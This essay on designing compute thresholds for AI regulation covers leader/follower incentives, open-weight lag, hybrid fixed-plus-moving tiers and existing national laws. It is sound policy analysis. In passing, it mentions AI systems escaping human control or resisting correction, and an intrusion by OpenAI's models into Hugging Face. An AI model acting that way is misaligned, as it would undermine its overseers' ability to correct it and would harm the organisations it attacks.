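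Public data do not show whether this is already happening in AI. In the table behind Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, at least eight open-weight models from five developers were trained with an estimated 4 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the European threshold. A company trying to avoid the law would have little reason to stop so far below the threshold, and limited budgets or chips are a simpler explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3 per cent below the threshold, looks more suspicious, but one model is not enough to show avoidance.

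Developers can also stay below an indexed threshold, since a run that is below a rising threshold today will stay below it. Indexing also gives them a reason to delay runs that would exceed the threshold. If the threshold rises in step with the largest runs, and those grow fivefold a year, a run 20 per cent above it becomes exempt after about six weeks, and a run at twice the threshold after about five months.

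### Leading or following

A small game with invented numbers shows when a developer would rather let a rival go first. Every six months, developers A and B each decide whether to train at the frontier or to follow six months behind, using what the leader's release has taught them. The table gives their profits for the half-year in millions of dollars, after training costs but before the cost of any legal duties:

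| | B leads | B follows |
|---|---|---|
| A leads | A 70, B 70 | A 100, B 60 |
| A follows | A 60, B 100 | A 50, B 50 |

Without regulation, both developers lead. A earns more by leading than by following, whether B leads (70 versus 60) or follows (100 versus 50).

Now suppose a law imposes duties only on models at the frontier. If one developer leads, its rival is exempt. If both hold back, nobody has moved the frontier and both are level with it, so both have duties. The rule described by Kumar and Manning would work this way, because it covers every new model close to the existing record. The results depend on what the duties cost:

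| Cost to a leader | Cost to a follower | Result | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Both lead | 65 and 65 |
| 20 | 0 | One leads, one follows | 80 and 60 |
| 45 | 0 | One leads, but would rather follow | 55 and 60 |
| 20 | 20 | Both lead | 50 and 50 |
| 20 | 12 | Both lead | 50 and 50 |

Duties that cost less than 10 change nobody's plans, because a second leader still earns more than a follower. If they cost more than 10, one of the two leaders becomes a follower. The remaining leader can then earn more than it would with no law. If the duties cost 20, for example, it earns 80 instead of 70, because it no longer has a rival at the frontier. A company confident of staying ahead might therefore welcome expensive duties that apply only to leaders.

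When the cost is above 40, the follower earns more than the leader, so each developer hopes the other will go first. If they must choose without knowing each other's plans, in the stable outcome each leads some of the time. The chance that neither leads in a given half-year rises from about 3 per cent at a cost of 20 to 17 per cent at a cost of 45. At the higher cost, the rule slows the frontier, although it still exempts neither developer when both wait.

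A law could exempt models that only match existing ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes an option like this, which would cover only models that go beyond those known to be safe. Two developers that both held back would then have no duties and earn 50 each. Once the duties cost more than 50, neither would lead, and the frontier would stop moving. People who want to slow AI down might count this as a success, but it would last only until a third developer found it worthwhile to lead.

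Applying the rules to followers too removes the reward for waiting. If leaders and followers both pay 20, leading is again the better choice whatever the rival does. Followers can have lighter duties, as long as the difference is less than the 10 that a second leader gains by staying at the frontier. However, both developers go back to racing, and the regulator has more companies to supervise.

The duties developers face today probably belong in the top row of the table, because publishing a safety framework and a report on each model costs little for a company with billions in revenue. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which is what the game predicts when duties cost little.

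Delay could hurt a developer much more than paperwork would. New models have led that index for a median of about seven weeks, so a two-month approval process that applied only to the leader could use up its whole lead. But if a better model helps its developer build the next one faster, leading is worth more than one half-year's profits, and it would take heavier duties to make any developer wait.

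### When a leader's run releases its rivals

If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, an exceptionally large run by the leader exempts its rivals, as model K's did in the earlier example. B loses its duties once A's largest run is more than ten times the size of B's.

A therefore has some reason to stay below that size, because B could use its compliance savings to cut prices or buy more chips. This incentive is weak, since a larger run could be worth far more to A than B's compliance costs.

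A very large run could even reduce A's own burden. If A trains one very large model and sells smaller ones distilled from it, the large model raises the threshold above the models that most customers use. A law would prevent this if it attached its duties to the developer or counted the large model's compute towards the distilled models.

For the same reason, companies have an interest in one another's reports. The leader has duties whatever total it declares, but that total determines which of its rivals have them too. The leader could keep rivals covered by declaring a low figure, or release them, along with its own smaller models, by declaring a high one. A regulator would therefore need audited figures even from a company that could not reduce its duties for the reported model by misstating the total.

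### Last year's frontier is still as capable

The main safety objection to a threshold that follows the leaders concerns fast followers, developers that reach the same capability some months later. A follower's new model may help an attacker as much as a model that the law covered a year earlier, yet the law does not cover it. It may even be more dangerous, because many followers publish their models' weights. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who publish weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

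Raising a threshold can loosen the rules for firms whose failure would still threaten others, as happened in American banking. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face the strictest federal standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $210 billion, had lighter requirements when it collapsed in March 2023, and the government used emergency powers to protect all its depositors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the lighter approach had weakened supervision, though it also blamed the bank's managers.

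How serious the objection is for AI depends partly on how far behind followers lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Edwards and Emberson used Epoch AI's capability index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on task length. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. AISI ran its own tests of hacking skills, and Epoch AI published Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

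| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
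| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures are well under a year. The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can train towards them. Raschka notes that developers of closed models may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

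AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was comparable overall to an American model from December 2025, and in hacking to one from February 2026. There is much less evidence about small developers that keep their weights private, and outsiders test their models less often.

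A threshold based on compute would treat these followers as much further behind than they are. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored about as well with 1/86 of the compute. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, an 86-fold difference in compute corresponds to a gap of almost three years.

When developers assess catastrophic risk under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), they can leave out information only if it is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot discount a danger because a rival has already published a model with the same knowledge. The rule applies only to developers above the threshold.

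### Whether defences improve in time

Defenders can prepare during the months between a leading developer's release and a follower's. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 piece *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that governments should use the buffer to strengthen defences, because they cannot keep a fixed capability out of reach for long.

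In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly think that rules aimed at the leaders may stay workable for longer than rules aimed at a fixed level of capability, but that society would have to adapt alongside them. They sort measures for adapting by where each would interrupt the harm. For example, if criminals use AI to write deceptive emails, a company can avoid the attack by hiding its staff's contact details, defend against it by training staff to recognise the emails, and remedy it by limiting what a thief could do with stolen data.

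The argument is most plausible for harms that people can detect, contain and repair. For election manipulation, Bernardi and colleagues list public awareness campaigns, labels showing where a video came from and, in extreme cases, a second vote. These measures don't have to work perfectly to be worth having, and officials can improve them after each election.

Hacking is a mixed case. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic announced the model in April, and by September Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in stressing the danger, but Lee and Barry's estimate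 for the same model implies a similar lag.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Browsers update themselves, but hospitals and power companies may run old equipment for years. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Open-weight followers also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the intrusion by OpenAI's models.

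A buffer of a few months is far too short to prepare for biological weapons. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Most of these take years, and a mistake could kill many people before anyone could correct it. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because companies were seeing clear warning signs in their own tests. Preparation that started then has had more than a year. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

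Toner's argument excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues, however, include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples. The two risks differ partly in speed. An institution that has handed too many decisions to software may be able to take some of them back, but that doesn't help against a system that resists correction from the start.

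The buffer can also be lengthened by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner or by delaying their spread. A threshold that covers only the leading developers helps with forecasting, provided their test results reach the people responsible for defences, but it does not delay followers. Toner would accept limited delays to lengthen the buffer, but warns that even a well-used buffer may be too short if several new threats arrive at once.

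### Standards set by the best performers

Some environmental laws also use a standard that moves with the leaders, but they apply it to everyone else. Japan's Top Runner programme, which dates from the late 1990s, bases its target for each product category on the most energy-efficient product on the market. Other large manufacturers must meet that target on average some years later. For hazardous air pollutants, the US Clean Air Act requires existing plants in large industries to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12 per cent.

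These laws require a follower to catch up with the leader's good performance, whereas a frontier-connected threshold exempts a follower because the leader is ahead. An AI law could copy the environmental approach by requiring every covered developer to match, after a delay, the best security and testing already in use among the leaders. A developer with strong safeguards would then gain an advantage over rivals that had yet to pay for them, which would reverse the incentive in the game, where the leader bears a cost that the follower avoids.

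Copying this approach for AI would be difficult. Engineers can measure a refrigerator's electricity use or a plant's emissions, but there is no agreed unit for how safely a company develops AI. The air pollution standards are also based on many plants, so no single company can do much to keep them lax. With only three or four leading AI developers, each could see that improving its safeguards would raise its own future minimum, and all of them might hold back. Manufacturers in Japan also have years to meet a target, while open-weight models trail leading ones by much less time.

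American pollution regulators have also had to decide whether to release companies from duties. From 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency held that a plant regulated as a major source of pollution stayed under the strict standards even if its emissions later fell. Critics objected that this removed a reason to cut pollution further, and the agency dropped the policy in 2018. Their objection does not apply to an AI model that falls below a rising threshold, because the model does so without becoming any less capable.

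## Combining a fixed floor with a moving top tier

A threshold that moves with the leading models stops covering a model once others overtake it, even if the model is still dangerous. A hybrid law can avoid this by applying basic duties to every model above a fixed floor and the heaviest duties only to models above a moving threshold. When a model falls behind, only the heaviest duties stop applying to it.

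### The rule

The hybrid rule has two conditions, and a model can meet either or both:

basic duties if the model shows dangerous capability C in a test

full duties if training compute ≥ R ÷ 10

C is an ability named in the law, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. R is the training compute of the largest run completed before the year began. Every developer that trains a model with at least 10^25 FLOP must have it tested for C. Below the moving threshold, whether the basic duties apply depends on the test result, and compute determines only which models need a test.

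The basic duties depend on what a model can do, so they still apply after other developers pull ahead. The full duties let a small staff focus on the largest new models, whose abilities people understand least. These duties should not depend on the test for C, because a leading model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for.

Because the test comes after training, a thief could steal a dangerous model before anyone knew it was dangerous. Developers should therefore follow the basic duties from the start of any run above 10^25 FLOP until the test clears the model.

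Existing laws give some guidance on which duties belong at which level. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, and found that all call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. Nearly all also require security measures. These four would make reasonable basic duties. Lawmakers disagree about outside evaluation, which California and New York dropped from their bills and Illinois made compulsory. It is expensive and few experts can do it, so it fits better among the full duties.

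### Ten models over three years

In this invented example, the largest run before the first year used 10^27 FLOP, and the record then grows fivefold a year. The moving threshold is therefore 10^26 in the first year, 5 × 10^26 in the second and 2.5 × 10^27 in the third. Eight of the ten models have the dangerous capability.

| Model | Year | Training compute | Has C | Fixed line at 10^26 | Moving line alone | Hybrid |
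|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 × 10^27 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
| B | 1 | 6 × 10^26 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
| C1 | 1 | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Missed | Missed | Basic duties |
| D | 1 | 3 × 10^25 | No | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt after test |
| E | 2 | 2.5 × 10^28 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
| F | 2 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Covered | Missed | Basic duties |
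| G | 2 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Missed | Missed | Basic duties |
| H | 3 | 1.25 × 10^29 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
| I | 3 | 2 × 10^26 | No | Covered | Exempt | Exempt after test |
| J | 3 | 8 × 10^24 | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The fixed threshold covers six models, including model I, a video generator without the capability, and misses three dangerous ones. The moving threshold covers four models and misses four dangerous ones. The hybrid covers seven and misses only model J, whose developer trained it so efficiently that it never had to be tested.

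Lowering the test trigger by a factor of three each year, to match improvements in training methods, would catch J. This would be more work than it appears from the list, which contains no harmless models of J's size, because a real regulator would have to deal with many. The alternative is to let the regulator order a test of any model it has reason to suspect, much as the European Commission can designate models below its threshold.

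This comparison of the regulator's workload assumes that every model covered by a fixed or moving threshold gets a full review each year. Models stay covered permanently under the fixed threshold, but leave coverage under the moving one when they fall below its current level. Under the hybrid, models with full duties get the same yearly review, and the regulator checks only the paperwork for models with basic duties.

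| Year | Fixed line: full reviews | Moving line: full reviews | Hybrid: full reviews | Hybrid: tests | Hybrid: paperwork checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The hybrid always takes more work than the moving line alone. Whether it takes less than the fixed line depends on how much work a test takes. If a paperwork check takes 5 per cent of the work of a full review, the hybrid takes less as long as a test takes under 40 per cent of the work of a full review. Developers could also pay for the tests, with the regulator checking a sample. The comparison would differ for a law like California's, which requires no full reviews.

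The real numbers would be larger. Based on Kumar and Manning's medians, a regulator would need to arrange roughly 40 tests a year and begin full reviews of about 15 new models. The number of models with basic duties would also keep growing, so those duties have to stay easy to supervise.

The floor also limits the damage from a single exceptionally large training run. Such a run may suddenly release rival models from their full duties, but any model with the dangerous capability keeps its basic duties.

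### Tiers in existing laws

The numerical tiers in current AI laws are fixed at both levels:

| Law | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 | The same developers, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No lower compute tier | At least 10^26, most advanced technology and serious risk, all together |

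Europe's relative definition of high-impact capabilities does not change this, because the number itself does not move.

The proposals described so far do not pair a fixed floor with an indexed top tier either. The recommendations the Governor of California announced in November come closest, but the announcement does not define the "powerful" models that would be under independent oversight.

Closer examples exist outside AI. The EU's Digital Services Act puts basic duties on most online platforms and heavier ones on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That figure is a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5 per cent or more. Under international banking rules, all large banks must hold a minimum amount of capital, and about 30 must hold more because of their importance to the world economy. Regulators score that importance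 every year, mostly by a bank's share of the total activity of large banks, so a bank can drop to a lower requirement just because others have grown faster.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, the act's safety duties apply only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced AI technology, and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

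The South Korean government took American rules into account when it set its compute threshold at 10^26. The threshold is in an enforcement decree, which the government can amend more easily than the Act. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the government amended the decree in July 2026 to fill in the details of changes to the Act. The threshold was still 10^26 in August.

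If officials take "most advanced" to mean close to the current leaders, this condition moves as an indexed threshold would. But a model must meet all three conditions, so the moving one can only remove models from the law. If "most advanced" means at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, South Korea's law would cover A, B, E and H in the invented example. These are the same four that the moving line covers alone, so the 10^26 threshold would make no difference. F would be exempt even though it exceeds 10^26 and has the dangerous capability. In a hybrid, each condition triggers its own duties, so a model that fails the moving condition still has the duties triggered by any others it meets.

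Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government believed no model in the world met the law's criteria when it took effect. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 and Grok 4 had already passed the compute threshold. Officials may have discounted outside estimates or thought that these models failed another condition. The Asia Business Daily had reported that no model met even the compute threshold, which suggests that officials discounted the estimates.

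A mistake about coverage has few consequences for now. The government promised at least a year without investigations or sanctions. Jie puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about $20,300), which a company pays only if it ignores an order to correct a violation.

The design may change soon. According to BSA, a working group that the science ministry launched in March 2026 is expected to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. A bill introduced in August would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety, Ahn (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. If designation did not depend on compute, it could cover a model like J.

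### Leaving the top tier

In the example, the full duties stop applying to B in the third year because the threshold rises above it. B is as capable as before, so lifting those duties makes sense only if somebody has reviewed B.

A better exit rule would keep a model in the top tier until other models have overtaken it and the regulator has finished at least one full review. If the review found a serious weakness, the full duties would continue until the developer fixed it. Because a slow regulator could hold a model in the top tier indefinitely, the law would need a deadline for the review, perhaps six months after the model falls below the threshold. With a deadline, some models may leave the top tier before their reviews are finished.

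The law could also delay exit from the top tier, as the Digital Services Act does by requiring a platform to spend a full year below the user threshold before it leaves the upper tier. The same delay would keep B in the top tier for the third year and raise the hybrid's total from eight full reviews to nine. With a threshold based on compute, the delay mainly gives the regulator time to finish its work. It matters more for an index based on capability scores, where a model could otherwise drop out and return whenever someone recalculated the scores.

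The duty to protect the weights should not end when others overtake a model, which is another reason to make security a basic duty.

The regulator should also be able to remove capability C from the floor's list if vaccines or better software defences make it much less dangerous, though such removals should be rare. The decision should depend on evidence about harm, not on how many models have the capability.

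### Notice and runs already under way

A platform that enters the upper tier of the Digital Services Act has four months to prepare. Four months from a model's release would be too long for AI, because rivals often overtake a leading model within weeks. South Korea's deadline is also too long for this reason. Developers must file their safety documents within three months of determining that a model is covered, according to Eichen in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

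Developers therefore need to know the moving threshold before they start training. The regulator could publish it each January and apply it to every training run that starts that year.

Developers are more likely to face unwelcome surprises at the floor, because the moving threshold can only rise, while at the floor the regulator may add a dangerous capability or lower the compute trigger for testing. Adding a capability justifies short notice, since the danger already exists. The regulator should give more notice before lowering the trigger, because the change brings in developers that may never have dealt with it before.

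A safe harbour can protect runs that began under an older trigger. Suppose a company starts a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in December, and the trigger falls from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 1 January. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100 chips, the run costs about $10 million. The safe harbour could spare the company the provisional duties during training but still require a test before release. The public's protection comes from the test, which adds little to the cost of changing plans halfway through.

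Without limits on the protection for runs already started, developers would start minimal runs in December just to keep the old trigger. The law could count a run as started only once it has used a tenth of its planned compute, and require the developer to file the plan with the regulator. The protection would end if the run exceeded the plan or lasted more than a year. The protection should never cover incident reports, which require no preparation during training.

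### Who calculates the index

The legislature should write the formula for the moving threshold into the statute and have an agency calculate the threshold from audited figures. If the agency misses its deadline, the previous threshold should stay in force. An outdated threshold would usually be too low, so the full duties would apply to a few extra models until the agency caught up.

A private organisation could supply some of the data, but the law limits how much it can decide. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours and wages for their competitors. A threshold based on a leading developer's unaudited report would raise a similar concern, because one company's figure would determine its rivals' duties. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculates the figures for a federal agency, but the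 agency keeps the power to decide. An AI regulator should keep that power too. EU law also restricts giving outside bodies broad discretion.

American federal agencies that adopt a private standard in a regulation can adopt only a particular version, and later versions do not apply until the agency approves them. An agency using Artificial Analysis's index would have had to approve each of the nine versions in 2026 or keep using an old one. This requirement would be inconvenient, but it would prevent a private company from changing other companies' duties by replacing a benchmark.

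A private measure can go wrong even when it has an established place in law. American financial rules relied on credit ratings from private agencies for decades. After many highly rated mortgage securities failed, Congress told regulators in 2010 to remove the ratings from their rules. A company that rates AI models could face conflicts of interest similar to those of the credit rating agencies if the developers it rates are also its customers.

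According to the Governor of California, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. The state could require anyone who supplies data for an index to meet similar standards. It should also publish as much of the calculation as trade secrets allow and let developers challenge the data.

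### Whether two tests are too many

One objection is that two tests double the complexity, because companies would need lawyers to track two boundaries and each would produce its own disputes. South Korea's rules give this objection some support. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both the rules for high-performance AI and separate rules for sensitive uses. BSA complains that companies must already read the Act, the decree and non-binding guidelines together, and that a draft ministerial notice would add a fourth layer.

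Much of BSA's complaint, however, is about vague terms. The draft notice counts all training-related computation unless it made no "substantial contribution" to the model's capabilities, but it defines neither that phrase nor "substantial modification." A company whose substantial modification turns someone else's model into a covered one takes on all the safety duties, including those for training it had no part in. Eichen lists changes to the deployment environment among the modifications that can make a company responsible, so a company may take on these duties without doing any training. A law with one threshold and these undefined terms would be harder to follow than a hybrid with two clear thresholds.

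The hybrid would add little work for most developers. J's developer only has to compare its compute with 10^25. The developers of D and I also need a test, after which they are exempt. Checking the moving threshold takes one more comparison with a published number. California's law already combines compute with revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would add a spending test.

The capability test is the expensive part, and a government that cannot run one could use compute for both levels. Developers would have basic duties for every model above 10^25 FLOP and full duties for every model above a tenth of the largest run. In the example, this covers the same seven models as the hybrid, plus D and I, which are harmless. It needs no tests, but two developers would have to do paperwork that doesn't improve safety, and J would still not be covered.

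A country with a small regulator might also struggle to maintain the index. ZDNet Korea reported in November that Australia had announced plans for independent evaluations, incident reporting and a new regulator, but had not yet decided which models its law would cover. Australia could set its own floor and each year adopt a top-tier threshold that another government has calculated.
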